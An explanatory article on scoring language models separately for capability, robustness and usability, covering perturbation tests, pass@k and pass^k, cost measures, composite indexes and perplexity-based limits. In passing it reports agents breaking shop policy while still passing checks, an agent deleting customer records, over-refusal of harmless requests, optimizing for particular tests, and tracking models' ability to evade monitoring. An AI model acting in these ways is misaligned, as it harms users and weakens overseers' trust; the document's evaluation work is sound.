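# Reporting capability, robustness and usability separately when evaluating language models

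## What capability, robustness and usability mean and how each is scored

Companies, researchers and public bodies compare large language models by giving them the same test problems, and many published comparisons give each model a single score. Models with the same score can behave very differently. One may fail when a customer rewords a request, while another may refuse to answer harmless questions or cost several times as much to run.

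For that reason many evaluators score more than one quality. A quality that they score and report by itself is an axis, and three axes cover much of what a buyer wants to know:

- Capability is how well a model does a task under the standard conditions of a test.
- Robustness is how much of that performance survives when the conditions change but the task does not.
- Usability is how much of a model's capability an ordinary user obtains, and at what cost in money, time and effort.

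Evaluators can average the three scores into one, report them side by side as a profile, or draw a Pareto chart, which excludes a model only if another is at least as good on every axis and better on at least one. People disagree about which to publish, and the disagreement depends partly on how the scores are produced.

### From test items to a clean score

Most scores come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a dataset and a metric that a research community has adopted as its shared way of comparing methods. *DICE* (Shrivastava, 2025), which proposes judging models by their context of use, uses this definition. The dataset is a list of test items, each a single question or problem. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls such a set of tasks an "evaluation" in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of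 Large Language Models* (2026). It notes that others reserve that word for the testing activity as a whole.

A harness is the software and settings that put the items to a model and score its answers. Multiple-choice questions are simple to score. A model that answers 640 of 800 items correctly has an accuracy of 80%. Agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, need a more elaborate harness. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer-service work, with a second language model playing the customer. In one task the customer wants to return a water bottle. When the conversation ends, the harness compares the shop's database with the single correct final state and searches the agent's messages for the sums of money the customer asked about. The agent scores 1 if both match and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent that books the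 return without asking the customer to confirm has broken the shop's policy but can still score 1.

The clean score, C, is the average score over all items in their unaltered form. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two interpretations of such an average: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on these exact items, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions from which the items are a sample. Generalized accuracy has a larger margin of error because the items are only a sample, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Buyers will nearly always care about generalized accuracy, because their own questions are not on the benchmark.

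A clean score also measures a model together with its harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks. It scored 45.9% in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. That gap is probably not typical. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fitted a statistical model to scores across benchmarks and found that the choice of language model affected scores about five times as much as the choice of harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of hard tasks at the median, but so did rerunning the same harness, a control that many comparisons lack. Some apparent harness effects are therefore noise. Still, a gap of nine or ten points for one model is enough to change its rank on a leaderboard where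 scores are close.

An aggregate score is one number computed from several scores. For example, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that averages results across different kinds of task. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Averaging capability with robustness and usability needs more justification, because it combines different kinds of quantities.

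### Three axes are a convention

The division into capability, robustness and usability is a convention, and other work divides evaluation differently. *From Performance to Purpose* (Levinson and Feldman, 2026) uses four domains: performance, interaction, operations and governance. It places robustness under performance, next to accuracy, and cost under operations. HELM, a Stanford benchmark from 2022, used seven metrics, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats average benchmark accuracy as a measure of capability only and sets out six further dimensions of reliability, including whether operators can detect and reverse a failure.

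Shrivastava lists five dimensions that apply in every setting: faithfulness to instructions, coherence, robustness, honesty about the limits of the model's knowledge, and efficiency. Shrivastava deliberately leaves accuracy out because brainstorming, creative writing and subjective decisions have no correct answer to compare with. This is also a limitation of the capability axis, which works best where someone can define success.

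All five of these schemes include robustness in some form, but none has an axis called usability, so readers should first check what usability means in any comparison. The three-way split also omits some things, such as how much damage a model does when it fails. An agent that deletes a customer's records can get the same zero for the task as one that simply gives up.

### Difference, ratio and relative loss

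To measure robustness, an evaluator retests the model after a perturbation, a deliberate change to a test item or its surroundings that keeps the task solvable and its goal the same. The model's score on this retest is the perturbed score, P.

Keeping the task solvable takes care. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) changed one of four things at a time: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier work, or the description of the tools. For each, they removed needed information, added irrelevant information, or inserted wrong information, making twelve combinations. They applied each combination to 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, which gave 300 perturbed runs per model on each benchmark. A separate language model checked that each altered task kept its goal and could still be completed.

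One of their cases removes the acquiring company's own trading multiple from the notes for a takeover calculation that needs it. The correct answer is still about 5.87 billion dollars, but the agent has to notice the gap and ask for the number. It is debatable whether this is still the same task, because the clean version did not require asking for missing facts. Perturbation tests involve many such judgement calls, and P depends on them.

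Three formulas compare P with C:

- the difference, C − P, in points;
- the ratio, P/C, which is the share of performance that survives;
- the relative loss, 100(C − P)/C, which is the share lost, in per cent.

Ratio and relative loss always rank models the same way, since one is just the other turned round. The difference can disagree with both. Take two invented models, M and N:

| Model | C | P | Difference | Ratio | Relative loss |
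|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0.75 | 25% |
| N | 40 | 24 | 16 | 0.60 | 40% |

N is more robust by the difference, because it lost 16 points and M lost 20, but M is more robust by the ratio, because it kept three quarters of its performance and N kept three fifths. The two measures also rank some real models in opposite orders. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tool-use tasks, Xu and colleagues found that Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High fell from 16.0 to 8.3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K3 fell from 32.0 to 23.0. Hunyuan-3-High lost fewer points (7.7 against 9.0) but a much larger share of its original score (48.1% against 28.1%).

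Xu and colleagues report the relative loss so that a model with a low clean score doesn't look robust merely because it has few points to lose. This seems right, since a model that scores 5 cannot drop by more than 5 points. But when the clean score is low, a single task can change the relative loss a lot. Hunyuan-3-High's clean score of 16.0 on 25 tasks amounts to four solved tasks. With the same perturbed score, its relative loss would have been 31% if it had solved one clean task fewer and 59% if it had solved one more.

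The ratio also doesn't measure how much failures increase. M's failures double, from 20 to 40 in every hundred tasks, while N's grow by about a quarter, from 60 to 76. Someone who has to clean up after each error may reasonably find M's change more alarming, even though M still fails less often. Rabanser and colleagues also cap the ratio at 1, so a model that does better on the perturbed items gets no bonus. The simplest way to address these problems is to report C and P themselves, so that readers can compute whichever formula suits their purpose.

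### Repeated runs: pass@k and pass^k

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same model can succeed at a task once and fail at it an hour later with nothing changed. Evaluators therefore run items several times, and then have to decide what to do with a mixed record. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that this choice changes what the score measures, and two statistics with confusingly similar names show how much:

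- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds.
- pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k tries succeed.

When k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal the ordinary success rate, but they diverge quickly as k increases. If a model has a 90% chance of succeeding at a task on each independent try, its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%, while its pass@8 is 99.999999%.

An evaluator who has recorded n tries at a task, c of them successful, can estimate both pass^k and pass@k from all the possible groups of k tries. The share of groups in which every try succeeded, (c choose k)/(n choose k), estimates pass^k. The share with at least one success, 1 − ((n − c) choose k)/(n choose k), estimates pass@k. With four tries, three of them successful, there are six possible pairs. Three pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 50%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2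 is 100%. The evaluator then averages each estimate over tasks. The formulas assume that the tries are interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this holds only if earlier tries leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. For example, if the first try really cancels a booking, the second try is a different task.

The appropriate statistic depends on how failures are caught. The pass@k statistic comes from code generation, where automatic tests can pick out one working program from many attempts. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where a shop needs the agent to handle the same kind of request correctly and repeatedly.

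The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time can be large. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, succeeded at least once on 89.35% of the tasks and all 20 times on 10.93%. Its ordinary success rate across the same runs was 51.70%.

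Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of all tries and in all 20 tries on 47.53% of tasks. If every try had an independent 66.5% chance of success, the second figure would be about 0.03%, so its successes must cluster by task. It solved roughly 241 tasks every time and succeeded in a little over a third of tries on the remaining 266. The 43% in the earlier example therefore holds for one task with a known success rate, but raising a benchmark average to the eighth power doesn't give a sound estimate of how often a model would succeed eight times in a row across different tasks.

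Some researchers count all this as robustness. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts agent tests to Southeast Asian languages, divides the rate of success on every try by the single-try success rate and calls the result a robustness measure. Under the definition above, it measures what is usually called consistency, because only chance varies between tries. The distinction is slightly blurred in *τ-bench*, where the simulated customer rewords its messages in every run, which is already a small perturbation.

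### What counts as usability

Outside AI, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), part 11 of the international standard ISO 9241, defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals in a specified context of use with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users achieve their goals. Efficiency is the time, effort, money and materials they use relative to the results. Satisfaction is how far their physical, mental and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations.

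Usability in this sense is an outcome of somebody using a product for some purpose, and the standard adds that it "is not an attribute of a product". Strictly speaking, then, a language model has a usability score only for given users and a given task, and a score that leaves those out is at best a proxy. Research on language models has not settled on one proxy. The usability axis defined above keeps effectiveness and efficiency but drops satisfaction. That is a real loss, but perhaps a tolerable one, since a user can be satisfied with a wrong answer.

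One measure is the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. For example, a tester might ask how to kill a stuck computer process to see whether the word "kill" triggers a refusal. Automated counts often search for typical refusal phrases, so they miss refusals where the model changes the subject instead. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the model handles harmful requests, because a model that never refuses anything scores a perfect 0%.

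Instruction following is the share of a user's instructions, such as a word limit or a required format, that the model obeys. Shrivastava counts an answer that is in the wrong format or padded with irrelevant details as an instruction-following failure, even if its content is right. This measure overlaps with capability, because a harness may mark a correct answer wrong because of its format.

Cost and time scores depend on what the totals are divided by. Artificial Analysis (2026) divides the total cost, time and output tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) of running its index by the number of tasks, solved or not. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* divides by the number of successes instead, and includes the cost of failed attempts, recovery and human review. Suppose one model costs $40 for 100 tasks and solves 20 of them, while another costs $60 and solves 60. The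 first model costs less per task ($0.40 against $0.60) but twice as much per solved task ($2.00 against $1.00), and these figures exclude the cost of paying a person to find its 80 failures.

Averages can mislead here as well. When Xu and colleagues perturbed the tasks given to Hunyuan-3-High, the mean number of tokens used in a successful run rose by 73% while the median barely moved, because a few runs used far more tokens. A typical user would not have noticed the change, but it would have raised the total bill considerably.

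The measure closest to the ISO definition of usability is how well real people succeed when working with the model. In a human uplift study, researchers compare what people achieve with the model to what they achieve with existing means, such as an internet search. NIST's ARIA programme is a step towards this kind of measurement, since its metrics combine expert annotation with feedback from human testers, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

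Simulated users are cheaper than real ones, but they make agents look better. In Li and colleagues' business tasks, the simulated user cooperates, never changes the objective, and supplies more facts when the agent asks for them. Real customers lose their order numbers and change their minds halfway through. Success with a simulated user is therefore good evidence of an agent's capability in conversation, but weaker evidence of its usability.

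### Three invented models

Suppose an evaluator has made all these choices and scored three hypothetical models from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Robustness is the ratio P/C times 100. Usability is an agreed combination of the measures just described, in which fewer refusals and lower costs raise the score.

| Model | Capability | Robustness | Usability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
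| B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 65 | 85 | 70 |

(Model C is unrelated to the clean score C.) A leaderboard that printed only the average would show a three-way tie. In the profile, model A leads model B by 20 points in capability, a large gap by the standards of most leaderboards. Multiplying capability by the surviving share gives perturbed scores of 45 for model A, 49 for model B and 39 for model C. Model B therefore solves more tasks than model A under those perturbations.

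## The case for a single score

People who publish single scores have good reasons for doing so, even though the three-way tie between models A, B and C makes the average look like a poor way to report results. Most of those reasons are older than language models. Economists and statisticians had already argued over whether to compare countries by a single score.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) cites a review of more than 160 composite indicators, which combine several measures, for example of a country's technology or competitiveness, into one number. The handbook lists among their advantages that they summarise a complex reality for decision-makers, are easier for the public to interpret than many separate indicators, and show progress over time. It also warns that they can invite simplistic conclusions, that people may dispute the weights, that a total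 can hide a serious failing in one dimension, and that policy can go wrong when an index omits what is hard to measure.

The OECD handbook quotes a description of two schools. "Aggregators" believe that a single summary figure captures something real and gets the attention of the media and policymakers. "Non-aggregators" would stop at a good set of indicators, mainly because they consider any weighting arbitrary. The OECD takes neither side and says a composite indicator is justified by its fitness for the intended purpose and its acceptance among peers. The case for a single score therefore has to start from how people want to use it.

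### What one number makes possible

A company that will deploy only one model has to rank the candidates. If it gets separate scores for capability, robustness and usability, someone still has to decide whether model A's extra capability matters more than model B's extra robustness. That person will weigh the scores, probably without writing the weights down. A single score with a published formula at least lets other people see the weights and object to them.

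A single score also makes it easier to track progress over time. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about 40 benchmarks. It found that the best score on the index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. Data from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, show a similar but smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024. The index also shows which model was ahead and for how long. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. It would be very hard to see any of this in a table of 40 separate benchmark results, with different models leading on many of them.

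The order among the top models is much less certain than the trend. In one version of Epoch AI's table, Gemini 3 Pro leads with 154.0 (confidence interval 151.5 to 158.4) and GPT-5.2 has 152.0 (149.0 to 157.0). These intervals overlap heavily, so the two-point lead does not settle which model ranks higher.

Single scores can also limit cherry-picking. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* opens with the example of Gemini 3, which Google released with a table showing the model ahead on nineteen benchmarks. Google's selection may have been fair, but a developer that picks its own tests after seeing the results can nearly always find some on which its model does well. If an outside firm fixes the tests and weights before the model exists, the developer can't select them to suit its results.

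In practice the rules don't stay fixed for long. Artificial Analysis (2026) moved its Intelligence Index to version 4.1.1 in August, with new grader models and an updated test. Rankings stayed largely the same, but scores rose slightly. By late November the index was on version 5.0.1. Scores from different versions therefore aren't directly comparable, even if both are 63, and anyone drawing a trend has to rescore the old models.

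Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for professions such as law, healthcare and finance. The finance index, for example, gives 30% of its weight to multi-step office work and 25% to business knowledge. The firm bases these weights on how often each capability comes up in real tasks in the field. This weighting method is a decent answer to the objection that weights are arbitrary, but using a separate index for each profession means giving up the idea that one number suits everybody.

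### Weighted averages

The simplest kind of composite is a weighted average. These are the weights in version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index:

| Category | Evaluation | Kind of task | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long business projects | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across office software | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% |
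| Coding | FrontierCode | Changes to open-source programs | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific command-line tasks | 15% |
| Science | CritPt (hard subset) | Physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall of facts | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Knowledge and reasoning questions | 10% |

The total is the plain average of the four category scores. Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model profiles, gives the example of Mistral Large 4. It scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category. These average 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. That total understates how well the model does at office work and overstates how well it does at science.

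The total depends on more than the printed weights. AA-Briefcase compares pairs of submissions to produce an Elo rating, a type of score first used in chess. To make this rating comparable with percentages, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A gain of 100 Elo points then adds 5 points out of 100 on this evaluation and 0.75 points on the whole index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that effect without changing any weight in the table.

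Weights also determine how much of one quality offsets a lack of another. The 15% for AA-Omniscience consists of 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. A model gains one index point by raising its accuracy by 10 percentage points or by cutting its hallucination rate by 20. Whether that trade-off is right depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user, which will differ between a law firm and a novelist.

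The index covers some qualities beyond capability. It measures hallucination, and its AutomationBench-AA test gives no credit for a task in which the model does something the rules forbid. But none of the index's nine parts measures robustness, over-refusal or cost.

### Latent-trait models

A plain average counts correct answers to easy and very hard questions equally. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, points out that this assumes all questions are interchangeable, which is almost never true. Psychologists who design tests for people have long used latent-trait models instead. These models treat ability as a hidden quantity that makes correct answers more likely, and estimate it together with the difficulty of the questions. They also account for some questions being more informative about ability than others.

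Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, applied this idea to whole benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index is the public version of their method. Each model has one number for its capability, a. Each benchmark has a difficulty, d, and a slope, s, which determines how quickly scores on it go from low to high as models improve. An S-shaped curve connects the three. With the logistic function, the standard choice for such a curve, the expected score is

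score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(a − d)))

When a model's capability equals the difficulty, its expected score is 50%. A model whose capability is far below the difficulty scores about zero, or about chance level on a multiple-choice test, and one whose capability is far above it scores close to 100%. Fitting finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the recorded scores.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and their difficulties are 0 and 4. One model was tested only on the easy benchmark and scored 88%. Another was tested only on the hard one and scored 12%. The formula gives both models a capability of about 2, whereas comparing their average scores would put them 76 points apart. The method works only if enough other models have been tested on both benchmarks to establish how much harder one is than the other.

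The same formula explains why individual benchmarks are bad at showing long trends. If a model's capability rises from 4 to 6, its score on the easy benchmark barely rises, from 98.2% to 99.8%, while its score on the hard one goes from 50% to 88%. Ho and colleagues linked about 40 benchmarks to place around 200 models on one scale, and used it to estimate that the computing power developers need to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year. In simulated data, they could also detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. Such a warning would be very useful to anyone watching for AI that accelerates its own development, and it depends on having a single series to track.

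The score's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model that scores 150 is not 15% more capable than one that scores 130.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that describing a model by one number is an oversimplification, and that their index inherits the faults of its benchmarks. For example, developers can optimize a model for particular tests without improving it elsewhere. The method also assumes a single capability, so it will rank models even if no such capability exists. Evidence that one number loses little information must therefore come from how well it predicts the separate scores.

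### One dimension, or nearly

Epoch AI reports that a model's index score usually predicts its results on the individual benchmarks very well. To see what the index misses, the group also ran a principal component analysis, which doesn't assume a single capability. This method finds a weighted sum of the benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

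The analysis used the data behind the index, limited to benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar (the largest were 0.19 to 0.30), so a model that scored high on it tended to do well on all the benchmarks. Epoch AI compared the remaining components with those the same analysis finds in random data of the same shape. The second was borderline significant, and the others were no larger than noise would produce.

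The second component gave high weights to tests of agents that work in a simulated company, operate a computer or play the factory-building game Factorio. It gave negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The top five models on it were all versions of Claude and the bottom five were all from OpenAI, so the author calls it "Claudiness". The models were from 2024 and 2025, so the result doesn't show what either company's models are good at now.

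This does support the single score, but accounting for half the variance isn't enough to show that a single score "loses little". Most of the other half may be noise, in which case a single number discards little of value. But with a data set of this size, small real differences between models would be hard to tell from noise.

Two features of the analysis may also make the scores look more uniform than they are. Many models had no scores on many of the benchmarks, so the author estimated the missing scores from the five most similar cases, which tends to strengthen any existing pattern. The data also mix models released more than a year apart. Newer models beat older ones on nearly everything, which is enough to produce a strong common component. A buyer usually chooses between models of about the same age, and the benchmarks may agree less among these models.

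Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would explain why benchmark scores move together. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer that improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, but developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds.

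The author takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agents that write code and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. The author thinks developers' heavy spending on specialized training data for particular industries may be stronger evidence, since some of that spending would be wasted if one ability drove everything. Even this is inconclusive, because the specialized training might generalize well too.

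If capability, robustness and usability rise together because of some underlying property of the model, a single score measures that property. If they rise together only because some developers spend more on all three, the score mostly measures that spending, and it will stop predicting the separate scores if developers start to specialize.

### Qualities that no benchmark in the set measures

This kind of analysis can only find patterns among the columns included in it. A column for accuracy on reworded questions would fit the first component if robustness rises with capability, and would show up separately if it doesn't. Without that column, the output is the same in both cases. Agreement among capability benchmarks is therefore no evidence that capability agrees with robustness or usability, which has to be tested with data on those qualities.

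Adding more capability benchmarks doesn't help either. Federiakin notes that a very long test has almost no random error but can still systematically leave out important aspects of what it is supposed to measure. Averaging 400 capability benchmarks instead of 40 would make the score more precise but no more informative about refusals.

If one ability drives performance on everything, robustness might well improve along with benchmark scores. But if developers improve only what they choose to work on, they have less reason to work on a quality that no popular index includes, and it could easily lag behind.

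To help settle this, Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure no model has trained on it, and seeing whether scores on it follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so it is hard to say what counts as unusual. The author also suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do badly get more attention, which would bias the sample.

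### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

Late in 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly discussed perplexity, a single number that does not come from benchmarks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued for using it to compare AI developers and inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures the result of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower values are better. A loss of 0.99 means a perplexity of about 2.7, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose between 2.7 equally likely tokens.

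Pachocki chose loss because he thinks modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has also remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. OpenAI's loss figures are a clear example of the trend-line argument for a single score. The company published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private set of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to these figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

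Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss "and other measurements", so his plan did not rely on perplexity alone. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but argued that basing a limit on it has three drawbacks, which the Japanese news report *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) summarises. Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. A company can shift the number by changing how it sets up the training or formats the test. And a cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which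 may be more dangerous.

The evidence for the first drawback is a group of OpenAI models. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) picks out GPT-4o and o1, which have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The table sets the figures that the two news outlets give from Kaplan's post beside the scores on Epoch AI's public index:

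| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

(Epoch AI's score for GPT-4o is for the May 2024 version.) The gap between GPT-4o and o1 is 14 or 15 points on both indexes, and on Epoch AI's index it is well outside the confidence intervals. The two indexes are not independent, since Anthropic uses Epoch AI's method on its own mix of internal and external benchmarks, but a gap that large would still be difficult to dismiss. GPT-4.5 is a bigger problem for using loss as a measure, because it has the lowest loss of the four models and still scores about 10 points below o3.

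Other comparisons show the same pattern. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. On Epoch AI's index, the same two models are 26 points apart. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the effect for reasoning models that anyone can download. At fixed perplexity, their scores on Epoch AI's index still rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this also holds for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

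Comparing companies is harder still because each one measures loss on its own code. According to oaoage, only the slopes of the curves are comparable, not the levels. Even within one company, a change in how text is split into tokens can change the measured loss, and thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Kaplan's second and third drawbacks also weaken the argument that a number fixed in advance is harder to manipulate. Fixing the number does stop the people who report results from choosing their favourite test afterwards. But developers still know which number counts, and they can work to improve that number or move their effort to whatever it leaves out.

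Kaplan objects to relying on loss alone, and he uses a composite index to make his case. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. An index like the one in the table can track overall capability, but it would not show whether a model could evade monitoring.

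## The case for reporting the axes separately

Supporters of separate scores want evaluators to report each quality on its own and let users decide how much each one matters, mainly because users have different priorities. A company that puts a model on phones may care most about efficiency, while a hospital may care most about whether the model's stated confidence can be trusted.

### HELM's seven metrics

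The best-known attempt to act on this is HELM, the Stanford benchmark. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues used it to test 30 models on 16 core scenarios, each a type of task in a particular domain. They used seven metrics: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations of scenario and metric, or 87.5%.

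Earlier benchmarks mostly scored accuracy and left other qualities to special datasets. A model's accuracy might be measured on exam questions and its toxicity on prompts written to provoke it, so nobody could tell how toxic the model was on the tasks where it was accurate. Liang and colleagues measured all the metrics on the same tasks, as far as they could, to reveal trade-offs and keep metrics other than accuracy from becoming "second-class citizens".

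HELM tested every model on the same core scenarios. Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9% of these scenarios, and some prominent models had no dataset in common. HELM raised the average to 96%.

HELM's rankings always separated results less than its tables did. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023), HELM ranked models by their mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over the 16 scenarios. A year after HELM's original release, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) introduced *HELM Lite*, a smaller benchmark that covered only capabilities. They dropped the robustness and fairness tests because scores on those tests, "at least the simple ones" they had used, had correlated well with accuracy. They dropped calibration because many newer models no longer revealed the probabilities needed to compute it, and a retrieval test because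 it cost too much.

The correlation between accuracy and robustness comes from simple perturbations and models from 2022, so it is weak evidence for leaving robustness out today. It is still a serious argument, because paying to measure robustness is wasteful if the results only repeat the accuracy scores.

The more recent leaderboards from HELM, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs, look much like other leaderboards. The one for long documents, published in September 2025, lists a mean score for each model, followed by five columns of accuracy on different tasks. *HELM Arabic* (2025) also compares models by a mean score. One of its seven benchmarks tests safety, using both attacks and harmless requests that contain sensitive words, and the mean combines that safety score with scores on school-exam questions.

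HELM has been in maintenance mode since June 1, 2026, and Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* rules out adding new evaluations to the leaderboards. Anyone can still run the software to measure efficiency, bias and toxicity.

### Compensation and the choice of mean

The main objection to averaging the axes is that a gain on one can compensate for a loss on another. Model A ties with model B, which scores 70 on everything, because A's 90 in capability makes up for its 50 in robustness. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) gives a similar example from within one benchmark. A model that gets 90% in microbiology and 50% in plant biology averages 70%, which doesn't accurately describe its knowledge of either subject.

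Some ways of combining scores let a high score make up for a low one less than the ordinary (arithmetic) mean does. The geometric mean of three scores is the cube root of their product. The harmonic mean is 3 divided by the sum of 1/score. The minimum is the lowest score. The table applies each formula to models A, B and C. The fifth column gives the number of capability points that would offset model A losing one more point of robustness, for small changes. The last column gives the capability score model A would need to tie with model B.

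| Formula | A | B | C | Capability points per robustness point, for A | Capability A needs to tie with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 70 | 70 | 1 | 90 |
| Geometric mean | 68.0 | 70 | 69.2 | 1.8 | 98 |
| Harmonic mean | 66.1 | 70 | 68.5 | 3.24 | 117 |
| Minimum | 50 | 70 | 60 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

Under the arithmetic mean, a one-point gain on one axis offsets a one-point loss on another, however low either score is. Under the geometric mean, equal percentage changes offset each other. One point is 2% of model A's robustness score of 50, so offsetting its loss takes a 2% gain in capability, or 1.8 points on a score of 90. Under the harmonic mean, the required gain is the square of the ratio between the two scores, (90/50)², or 3.24 points. With this mean, model A can't catch model B, because capability stops at 100. Under the minimum, no gain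 on another axis compensates for the lowest score.

All three alternatives put model B first because they reward even scores, and model B scores the same on every axis. Someone who uses a model for hard problems, words requests carefully and checks every answer could sensibly prefer model A. Choosing the harmonic mean is a value judgement, just as choosing weights is, but it is harder to spot because the weights still look equal.

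These formulas also work only if the axes share a scale, so that 50 is about equally bad on each. On HELM's long-document leaderboard, the summarisation score measures overlap with a reference summary, and the best model gets 0.176. A harmonic mean would penalise every model as if it summarised terribly. An arithmetic mean gives summarisation too little weight. Summarisation scores run from 0.110 to 0.176, while scores on one of the question-answering tasks run from 0.56 to 0.88, so summarisation has about a fifth as much influence on the mean as that task does. Llama 4 Scout had the highest summarisation score but came eighth out of 11 overall.

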